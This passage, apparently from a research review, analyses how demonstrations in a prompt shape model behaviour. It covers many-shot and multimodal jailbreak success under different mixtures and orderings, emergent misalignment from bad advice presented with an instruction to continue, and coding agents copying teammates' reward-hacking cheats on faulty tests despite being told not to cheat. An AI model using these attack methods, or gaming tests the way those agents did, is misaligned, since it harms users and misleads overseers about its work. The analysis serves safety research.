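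In one of Kim and colleagues' results, length seems to matter more than content. Their half-and-half prompt with 512 demonstrations contains 256 harmful ones, the same number as their prompt of 256 harmful demonstrations alone. Adding the 256 harmless demonstrations raised the success rate from 4.0% to 67.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 6.8% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, both increases occurred with the hostile instruction and close to the models' maximum length. For Llama-3.1-70B, similar comparisons between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens show almost no change.

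The dilution that Dai and Patel measured in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma therefore combines the effects of the benign examples' content and their length. If length made those models more compliant, the benign content must have protected them more than the regression suggests. If length made them refuse more, as it did with GPT-4.1-nano, some of the apparent dilution came from length rather than content. OLMo's near-zero result could mean that benign demonstrations had no influence, or that the effects of their content and length cancelled out.

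## Does the order of the examples matter, and does drift keep growing?

Adding benign demonstrations to a prompt changes both its content and its length. Reordering the demonstrations keeps both the same, so any change in the compliance rate must come from their order.

Dai and Patel compared five ways of ordering 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations in a prompt. The harmful ones came last, first, between two blocks of 16 benign ones, alternating with the benign ones, or at random positions.

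Llama, Gemma and OLMo all complied most often when the harmful demonstrations came last. Alternating and random orders came next, with similar rates, and putting the harmful demonstrations first or in the middle produced the least compliance. Compliance rates varied across orders by about 35 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, 19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B. These effects are large, given that tripling the number of harmful demonstrations, from 16 to 48 out of 64, raised Llama's rate by 27.5 points. GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly reacts to demonstrations, varied by only 1 or 2 points.

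### Why the end of the prompt seems to matter most

The most informative result is that the first and middle orders produce nearly the same compliance. If influence faded slowly with distance, the middle order should produce clearly more, because its harmful demonstrations are 16 places closer to the final request. In both orders, the last 16 demonstrations are all benign.

To see what the tie implies, suppose a demonstration's influence halves for every 4 places further from the request, or for every 32. The table gives the share of the total influence that the harmful demonstrations would have in each case.

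| Position of the harmful demonstrations | Harmful among the last 16 | Share if influence halves every 4 places | Share if it halves every 32 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 16 | 99.6% | 67% |
| Alternating | 8 | 46% | 49% |
| Random | 8 on average | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Middle | 0 | 6% | 47% |
| First | 0 | 0.4% | 33% |

With slow fading, the middle order would be close to the alternating one and well above the first. With fast fading, the five orders fall into the three groups that Dai and Patel observed. The figure of four places is only an illustration. Another possible explanation is that models give extra weight to the very start of a prompt, which could make up for the greater distance in the first order.

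Dai and Patel also tried unequal mixtures. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful ones came last, and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Its rate without demonstrations was 22.4%, so the harmful examples had a large effect only when they came right before the request. Llama was a partial exception, complying slightly more often with the harmful demonstrations first (19.7%) than with them alternating (16.7%) or at random positions (15.8%), though all three rates were far below its 33.8% rate without demonstrations.

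With 48 harmful and 16 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). The alternation stopped when the benign demonstrations ran out, so the last 32 demonstrations were harmful in both orders. The difference is therefore not evidence against a recency effect.

The dilution experiments always put the benign demonstrations first, where they probably had the least influence because of the recency effect. Dilution might be stronger with the benign demonstrations last, and OLMo's near-zero result may hold only when they come before the harmful ones. The ordering test can't show whether late benign demonstrations actively reduce compliance or just move the harmful ones further from the end of the prompt.

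### Recency on other tasks

Recency effects also appear in tasks unrelated to safety. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical image questions, includes 69 problems where at least one example has the same answer as the final question. Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last example had that answer than when only earlier ones did. When the first example had it, accuracy was up to 47 points lower. These differences suggest that some models partly copy the latest answer.

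A model can also contain a correction for recency. When Gao and Gao disabled the "brake" heads that lower the probability of the most recent label, the model became biased towards that label. The size of the recency effect may therefore depend on how well a model's correction matches its bias, although nobody has looked for such heads in the models that Dai and Patel tested.

Testing only random shuffles can hide the effect of order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) shuffled the same demonstrations five times and measured how much accuracy varied. With many demonstrations, the variation was small on tasks that needed no reasoning, but on reasoning tasks it grew as demonstrations were added. Low variation between shuffles doesn't contradict Dai and Patel, because shuffles almost never produce an extreme order. For example, a random shuffle of 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations would put harmful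 ones in all of the last 16 positions about once in 800,000 tries.

### The claim that placement doesn't matter

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the effect of demonstrations depends on the accumulated evidence and not on its order. This follows from the simplified form of its theory, in which 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations change the log-odds of harmful behaviour by 32α − 32β in any order. That form predicts no difference between Dai and Patel's five orders.

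The paper's more general formula lets the evidence from each demonstration depend on earlier ones, so order could matter. The effect of order disappears only when α and β become fixed averages.

The claim is based on the multi-turn test, which spread the same demonstrations over several turns but didn't reorder the harmful and benign ones. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B again rose with the number and share of harmful demonstrations, so the attack also works across turns. But without reordering, the test can't show whether a harmful demonstration has more influence at the end.

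Even this change in format had some effect. With eight harmful demonstrations, success rates were 4 to 6 percentage points lower over several turns than in a single turn (47.1% versus 53.1% for text attacks, for example). Dai and Patel's result is much better evidence about order because they tested it directly, though they used text-only prompts and different models.

### Do earlier verdicts keep changing later ones?

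If the latest examples matter most, a long conversation might eventually stop changing a model's behaviour, because the influence of new turns would replace that of old ones instead of adding to it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the effect of a conversation's history grows with its length. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy.

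Each of the 63 test items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. In these histories, 90% of the answers were "no", 90% were "yes", or the two were evenly split. Temkit repeated each condition ten times and calculated a bias score:

bias score = share of target answers with the history − share of target answers without it

The target was "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories and "no" after the other two kinds. The table gives the average scores and what they imply about "yes" answers.

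| History | Target answer | Bias score (points) | Implied change in "yes" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | no | −11.3 | +11.3 |
| Even split | no | −10.1 | +10.1 |
| 90% "yes" | yes | +5.3 | +5.3 |

Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but the formula implies that all three kinds of history made "yes" more common. Other results in the paper support the formula. On code review, Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of only 14% without a history. After 50 evenly split judgements its bias score was −45 points, which can't be a rise in "no" answers because "no" was already too common to rise by that much.

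The study shows that earlier judgements can change later ones. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, and the effect was larger on items where the model was initially uncertain. The study doesn't show that models copy the majority of their earlier verdicts. If the formula is right, mostly-"no" histories produced more extra "yes" answers than mostly-"yes" histories did.

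The even-split result suggests that much of the shift comes from having judged other items at all. A control experiment on code review supports this. When Temkit replaced the 50 judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, the bias score shrank from −30 to −5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −45 to −18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a long conversation alone explains only part of the effect. Temkit attributes the rest mostly to the direction of the earlier verdicts, but an evenly split history has no overall direction.

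### A flat curve from 5 to 50 turns

The bias score was almost the same after 5 turns as after 50, with a fitted straight line changing by only about 0.2 points. This average could have hidden growth because the target answer differs between histories, but the score was also nearly flat within each kind of history. The evenly split histories showed a small but statistically significant change with length.

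Temkit tested no histories shorter than five turns, so the effect could have levelled off after one turn or after five. The curve also wasn't flat for every model. In direct measurements on code review, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and by 13 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

Temkit also reports that position is irrelevant, which seems to contradict Dai and Patel, but the test can't show whether position matters. Five mostly-"no" turns were placed at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation whose other 45 turns were evenly split. The bias scores, averaged over GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, were −36, −39 and −38 points respectively. The same two models averaged −37.5 after 50 evenly split turns, so the five mostly-"no" turns had no detectable effect in any position.

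### Does drift settle at a stable level?

*Drift No More?* measured drift by comparing a model with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the user's original goal. At each turn, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence = sum over possible next tokens of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the tested model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and GPT-4.1 gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19.

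The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, from the τ-bench benchmark, the models played customers with fixed goals in conversations about shopping and flights. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing in either task.

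To estimate the level at which it settled, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so −a/b was 20.4.

This fit is weak evidence for a stable level, because random fluctuation also makes b negative. For example, in the invented divergence series 10, 14, 11, 15, 12, 16, 13, 17, the average of each successive pair rises steadily from 12 to 15, yet the fit gives b = −1.5 and a "stable" level of 13.7. The rewriting task had only eight turns, too few to distinguish a plateau from slow growth hidden by noise.

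The study could also miss drift shared by both models, because the reference model, GPT-4.1, read the same history as the tested model. If the conversation pulled both in the same direction, the divergence between them could stay constant.

Reminding the models of the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 helped somewhat in the customer conversations. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge rated the replies about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for how well they fitted the customer's profile and goal. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

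Drift can also peak partway through a long conversation, rather than levelling off or growing steadily. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with voice assistants for older adults. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. The subject of a conversation may matter more than the number of turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of three open models. The activations moved away from the usual assistant persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in coding conversations.

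### Why many-shot attacks keep growing

In the many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0, by contrast, Anil and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. The results may differ partly because the studies stopped at different lengths. The attack's success rates rose sharply only beyond 16 demonstrations, so a test of eight turns of rewriting could have missed a similarly late change. This explains Temkit's result less easily, because that shift had already appeared after five turns and then stopped growing.

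The content of the examples probably matters more. Temkit's histories contained only correct judgements, in which bad code failed and good code passed. The rule that best fits them is to judge each item on its merits, so 45 more of them give a model no new reason to change its answers. In a many-shot attack, each demonstration contradicts the model's safety training in the same way, so each one adds support for the same unwanted rule.

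The starting points also differ. A harmful answer can start out extremely improbable, while a yes-or-no verdict on a borderline item needs only a small push. But when Temkit's curve flattened and extra turns stopped having much effect, the models still had room to change, since the average shift was only about 5 to 11 points.

Older demonstrations can still have an effect despite the recency result. On deceptive requests, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.4% with 32 harmful demonstrations to 72.7% with 205, which would not have happened if only the last 16 counted. The older ones may have mattered because no later ones contradicted them. Anil and colleagues used only harmful demonstrations, in random order, while Dai and Patel kept the total at 64 in their ordering tests. Neither experiment shows whether a few benign demonstrations at the end would still outweigh several hundred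 harmful ones before them.

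## Does a bad example still teach when it is quoted, labelled as bad or rejected?

A many-shot attack presents harmful answers as the assistant's earlier replies. The same text could also appear in a prompt as a search result, a list of mistakes to avoid, or a colleague's work marked "rejected". If reading harmful text were enough to change a model's behaviour, the text would have the same effect in all of these cases.

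Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) by looking for emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour in one narrow area spreads to unrelated questions. For example, a model that has read reckless financial advice might also give harmful advice about friendship. Researchers first observed the effect after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues credit Afonin and colleagues with showing that examples in a prompt can also cause it, and that instructions to prioritise the context make it stronger.

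The earlier prompts listed questions with harmful answers and then left a space for the assistant's next answer. This both exposed the model to harmful text and cued it to continue the pattern. The new experiments separate the exposure from the cue.

### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

The main experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about either finance or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as demonstrations, each with its original question. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as documents to consult, without the questions. The model then answered one of 64 test questions. Ten different sets of eight answers gave 640 replies per condition for each topic.

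Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, to exclude nonsense. The misalignment rate measures bad answers to mostly harmless questions, so it isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

After finance demonstrations, 30.6% of replies were misaligned, and after sports demonstrations, 32.3% were. After documents on the same topics, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Demonstrations produced more misaligned replies than documents in all ten sets of answers on both topics. On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, the finance rates were still 28.6% after demonstrations and 1.1% after documents. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family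 back home, while after documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each reply found a similar gap. They rated 31.3% of sampled replies as misaligned after finance demonstrations and none after finance documents.

Liu and colleagues presented the same financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each, to find out which part of the presentation mattered.

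| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a header | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as third-party cases | 0.8% |
| Log of assistant replies | 3.9% |
| Log of assistant replies, plus an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
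| Documents, plus an instruction to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format isn't enough for a large effect, because the labelled pairs had that format and produced one misaligned reply in total. Presenting the text as the assistant's own replies isn't enough either, because the log had little effect until the prompt told the model to continue it. With that instruction, even documents had a large effect.

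The third-party label doesn't call the answers bad, but it worked about as well as the negative-example label, so the zero for negative examples doesn't show that calling an answer bad cancels its influence. Both labels probably worked because they presented the answers as material to read instead of a pattern to continue. The test used only one model, one topic and one set of answers.

### Harmful content and the instruction to continue

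Liu and colleagues next tested harmful and safe documents under two framings. The prompt either presented the documents neutrally or told the model to continue in the same way. Each safe document was within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful documents with the instruction to continue produced 54.3% misaligned replies for both finance and sports. The other three combinations produced none for finance and at most 1.4% for sports.

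The paper measures how much the two factors depend on each other with a difference of differences:

interaction = (harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral)

For sports, the difference between the two differences is (54.3 − 1.4) − (0 − 0) = 52.9 points. The effect therefore needed both harmful content and an instruction to continue it.

Ordinary instruction following would also produce this result, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A model told to imitate good or bad advice will give that kind of advice if it obeys. On the full set of 64 questions, a prompt that described a misaligned persona without giving any examples produced 68.8% misaligned replies for finance, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations.

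The original gap between demonstrations and documents is better evidence about in-context learning. Liu and colleagues replicated it with four prompt formats that contained no instruction to imitate. On new questions chosen to bring out bad traits, the gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points.

### Does it matter who produced the text?

Another experiment used real multi-turn conversations. The harmful answers appeared either in the assistant's earlier turns or as output from a tool, an external program that the model can call. The last message was either neutral or an instruction to continue the pattern. The experiment tested xAI's Grok 4.1 as well as Gemini. The table gives the share of misaligned replies, out of 105 in each condition.

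| Model and topic | Assistant, neutral | Assistant, continue | Tool, neutral | Tool, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction about equally often for both sources. Grok followed it much more often when the harmful answers came from the assistant's turns, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094 for finance and 0.063 for sports). The test treated the questions as only seven groups, so it had little power.

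Gemini's true misalignment rates may be higher than those in the table. A human rater judged all 11 sampled Gemini replies from the "continue" conditions to be misaligned, while the automated judge had flagged only 2 of them.

The low rates after a neutral message don't contradict the research on many-shot attacks, which use far more examples and end with another harmful request. This test looked at whether eight bad replies changed the answer to an unrelated question.

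### Models without a gap

Liu and colleagues found no misaligned replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 after either demonstrations or documents, but this screening test had only 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and Grok's rate after finance demonstrations, in a larger test, was 10.9%. The screening test could therefore have missed an effect as large as Grok's, though it rules out one as large as Gemini's.

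Kimi K2.5 gave misaligned replies 6.2% of the time after demonstrations of false beliefs and almost never after financial demonstrations. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between the two, even with 128 demonstrations. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

The effect in Gemini weakened with more demonstrations. Its rate for finance was 40.6% with two demonstrations and 39.7% with eight, but fell to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64 as refusals became more common. Many-shot attacks usually show the opposite pattern. The test used only one collection of examples, so the particular examples added at each step could be responsible for the drop.

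An explicit instruction can affect a model that demonstrations barely change. GPT-OSS-20B hardly reacted to harmful demonstrations in Dai and Patel's experiments, but it gave misaligned replies 20.3% of the time when Liu and colleagues told it to continue bad financial advice. Liu and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied the combination of bad advice and this instruction. Strengthening or weakening the pattern didn't change the replies consistently, so it may not cause the misalignment.

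### Mixed search results and a protective system prompt

Many AI products search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. Liu and colleagues imitated this with a collection that was half harmful and half safe, retrieving eight documents for each question. On average, the eight included about two harmful documents in finance and nearly four in sports.

When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of Gemini's answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect on unrelated questions was weaker. With the finance documents, 7 of 256 replies were misaligned with the instruction and none without it, a difference that wasn't significant after correction.

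The experiment had no condition with only harmful documents, so it can't show whether the safe documents diluted the effect of the harmful ones. Sports had a larger share of harmful documents and a higher rate of unsafe answers than the other topic, but the two topics differ in other ways too. In a separate test with false beliefs, the misalignment rate was below 1% whether a quarter, half or all of the documents were false, so documents presented as evidence had almost no effect to dilute.

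The clearest evidence that a label can stop a model from copying bad examples comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They gave Gemini user messages containing harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, sometimes with a false claim of authority. Without a system prompt, a separate message that normally takes priority over the user's text, 40.0% to 56.2% of replies were misaligned. When a system prompt described the material as untrusted evidence, 0 of 105 replies were misaligned in each of the four combinations of topic and attack.

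The model could still use the material when it had the system prompt. In a related test, Gemini correctly extracted a code from the untrusted text in all 64 cases with protection, but one attack reduced this to 15 of 64 without it. The system prompt changed both the description of the text and the priority of the instructions, so it isn't clear which change protected the model. Liu and colleagues also used fixed attacks and didn't try to design any to defeat the protection.

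### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Labels gave much less protection in experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

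Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The example clearly had a large effect, but these figures probably overstate it, because agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents told this but shown no example, 30 cheated. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

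Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the information around it. Most agents still copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record. The table shows how other changes to a record with an accepted cheat affected the share of agents that cheated.

| Change to the record | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
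| No labels | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 88% |
| No statement that passing code is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 81% |
| An honest teammate's note about stopping | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% |
| A note that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| A note that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| A note that the test is faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A header saying the record is only for information | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

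The honest teammate's note is close to a refusal demonstration, and it had almost no effect here.

Vaid also reports that the odds of copying were about 22 times as high for an accepted cheat as for a rejected, reversed or unlabelled one. This is compatible with the conclusion that rejection gave little protection, because the odds can fall a lot while most agents still cheat. The audit line lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%, which reduced the odds from 24:1 to about 2:1, a factor of about 11.

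Fewer agents cheated when an AI reviewer judged the code. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat copied it. The experiment had no comparison group without a reviewer, so it doesn't show how much the reviewer helped. A reviewer's rejection may be more believable than an automatic one. A working cheat passes the visible tests, so an agent that runs them can see that an automatic "rejected" label is wrong.

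Direct warnings worked better than most changes to the record. When the cheat had no label, a teammate's chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one.

One model never cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had an accepted cheat in view.

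### Why a label worked in one study and rejection did not in the other

The two studies measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues looked for bad answers to unrelated questions, which would suggest a broad change in behaviour. Vaid mostly looked for the same trick on the same problem, which an agent can reuse without its behaviour changing more broadly. The cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. But this was still cheating on a programming test, so it isn't evidence of emergent misalignment.

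The bad examples also differed in how useful they were for the task. Gemini could help someone who felt isolated without drawing on the examples of reckless financial advice. Vaid's agents, however, had no honest way to pass the faulty test, and the record contained code that would pass it even if the code was labelled "rejected".

Vaid distinguishes two ways a teammate's cheat could influence an agent. It could signal that cheating is allowed, or it could show the agent how to cheat. The statement about acceptance caused cheating without describing a method, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Both probably contribute. Rejecting a cheat can withdraw permission, but the agent has still seen how to do it.

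In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Breaking the regulation required no special method. When the prompt described a small fine and unlikely audits, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time. Adding that another company had been fined raised its rate to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. Adding that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was significant in only two models.

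These results fit the idea that bad consequences discourage copying more when the example offers no useful trick, but they are weak evidence for it because news of a fine also makes punishment seem more likely. Okamoto and colleagues gave the models a reason to expect a penalty, which a label such as "negative example" doesn't do.

The choice of model could also explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues tested the negative-example label only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Vaid didn't test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) did test Gemini 3.1 Pro on copying code. Its coding agents received, as references, a cheating teammate's programs that had all passed an exploitable check on other tasks. The table shows how often four models cheated after seeing ten references from one of two teammates, each of which cheated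 in a different way.

| Model | First teammate | Second teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gemini copied many of the first teammate's cheats, although bad advice in documents hardly affected it. This suggests that even a single model's response to bad examples depends on the task and how the examples are presented. However, none of the references were labelled as bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini would also copy a rejected cheat. Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, where genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce, several models kept cheating.

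### Labels in training data

A label that works in a prompt may not work when developers train a model on the same examples. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code that was either presented as correct or accompanied by warnings such as "do not use". The model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its answers before fine-tuning, 83.3% after training on the code presented as correct, and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings.

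Every answer from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning text. The model had apparently learned to write a warning followed by insecure code, rather than to avoid it. The rates of insecure code that Enkhbayar reports before fine-tuning and after each kind of training are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each condition may have had only 30 answers. If so, the warnings prevented about two insecure answers. A sample that small can't show that warnings have no effect, but the rise in insecure code from 16.7% to 76.7% is large enough to show that they didn't prevent the model from learning to write it.

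## What do mixed examples show about how models infer from context?

A label in the prompt stopped Gemini from copying bad advice, but warnings in training data did little to stop a small Llama model from learning to write insecure code. A good explanation of in-context learning would predict results like these, as well as the effects of mixing and reordering demonstrations. In the most developed explanation, a model starts with some probability of behaving in a certain way, and each demonstration is evidence that raises or lowers that probability according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

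### From hidden topics to hidden modes

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out this idea for ordinary tasks in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call the document's concept. In their example, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein (German) and Mahatma Gandhi (Indian), then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. These sentences fit the concept of a biography, where a nationality often follows a name, so GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

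The prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its probability before the prompt times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Suppose each demonstration is more probable under the right concept than under a wrong one, and the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities averages d. Then n demonstrations multiply the wrong concept's weight, relative to the right one's, by about e^(−nd). If d is 0.5, ten demonstrations reduce this relative weight to 0.7% of its original value, and twenty reduce it to 0.005%.

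Xie and colleagues prove that a model will infer the right concept if its training text comes from a certain kind of random process and each demonstration is informative enough to outweigh the oddness of a prompt that strings together unrelated sentences. They also assume that all the demonstrations share one concept and that this concept appeared in the model's training text. In their simulations, small models failed to learn from demonstrations of a new concept.

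The theorem assumes that all the examples in a prompt share a single concept, so it doesn't cover mixed prompts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't show that arbitrary natural-language prompts work as it describes.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* applies the same reasoning to just two hidden modes, safe and harmful. If λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode, the odds of that mode after reading the prompt are:

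odds = λ / (1 − λ) × product over demonstrations of P(demonstration | harmful mode) / P(demonstration | safe mode)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. On average, a harmful demonstration adds α to the log-odds and a benign one subtracts β. For k demonstrations with a harmful fraction r, this gives:

P(harmful mode) = σ(L₀ + k(rα − (1 − r)β))

L₀ is the starting log-odds, log(λ / (1 − λ)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability.

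A model in the harmful mode won't always give a harmful answer. If it does so with probability p_h in the harmful mode and p_s in the safe mode, then:

attack success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode)

With p_s at 10%, p_h at 90% and a 25% probability of the harmful mode, the attack would succeed 30% of the time.

The next table shows how the probability of the harmful mode changes with the mixture, for the invented values L₀ = −3, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

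| Harmful fraction | 8 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.008% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| 75% | 55.0% | 99.99% |

Without demonstrations, the probability would be 4.7%. If 25% of the demonstrations are harmful, it stays at 4.7% however long the prompt is, because the two kinds of evidence cancel. At any other fraction, a longer prompt pushes the model further towards one of the two modes.

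The study offers some evidence that two modes are enough. It fitted internal activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts with one to four clusters, and two clusters scored best on a measure that balances fit against complexity. But the two clusters could also reflect the fact that refusals and answers are different kinds of text, so this doesn't show that the model selects a safe or harmful mode before it writes.

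### The break-even mixture

The cancellation gives a simple way to compare the weights of harmful and benign demonstrations. If a mixed prompt has the same attack success rate as a prompt with no demonstrations, the evidence must sum to zero:

rα = (1 − r)β, so α / β = (1 − r) / r

At r = 25%, α / β is 3, so one harmful demonstration has as much weight as three benign ones. The calculation doesn't require p_h or p_s, because equal success rates imply equal probabilities of the harmful mode.

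The multimodal experiments include the necessary conditions. The table compares prompts containing two harmful and six benign demonstrations with prompts containing no demonstrations. The last column gives a second estimate of α / β, from image attacks with no demonstrations, with four harmful ones, and with four harmful and four benign ones. It treats the log-odds of a successful attack as the log-odds of the harmful mode, which is exact only if p_s is 0 and p_h is 1.

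| Model | Change, image (points) | Change, text | Change, image and text | Second estimate of α / β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.6 | −2.1 | −2.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +1.4 | +1.3 | −4.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.8 | +4.3 | −6.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.7 | −1.6 | −5.0 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | −0.7 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −4.0 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.4 | −2.8 | −3.9 | 5.4 |

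For image attacks, all seven models are within 2 points of break-even, which suggests a ratio of about three to one. For the combined attack, every model's rate is lower than it was without demonstrations. The benign demonstrations therefore more than cancelled the harmful ones, so the ratio must be below three to one.

The second estimate agrees with the first for only two of the seven models. It is imprecise, because some of the differences behind it are no larger than the reported variation between runs, but it puts the ratio above three for all of the other five models. The break-even calculation also depends on the rows whose standard deviations match suspiciously often. The three-to-one figure is therefore a rough description of short prompts with image attacks. If some of the "benign" demonstrations were refusals, we also can't use it to work out how many harmless answers, such as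 soup recipes, offset a harmful one.

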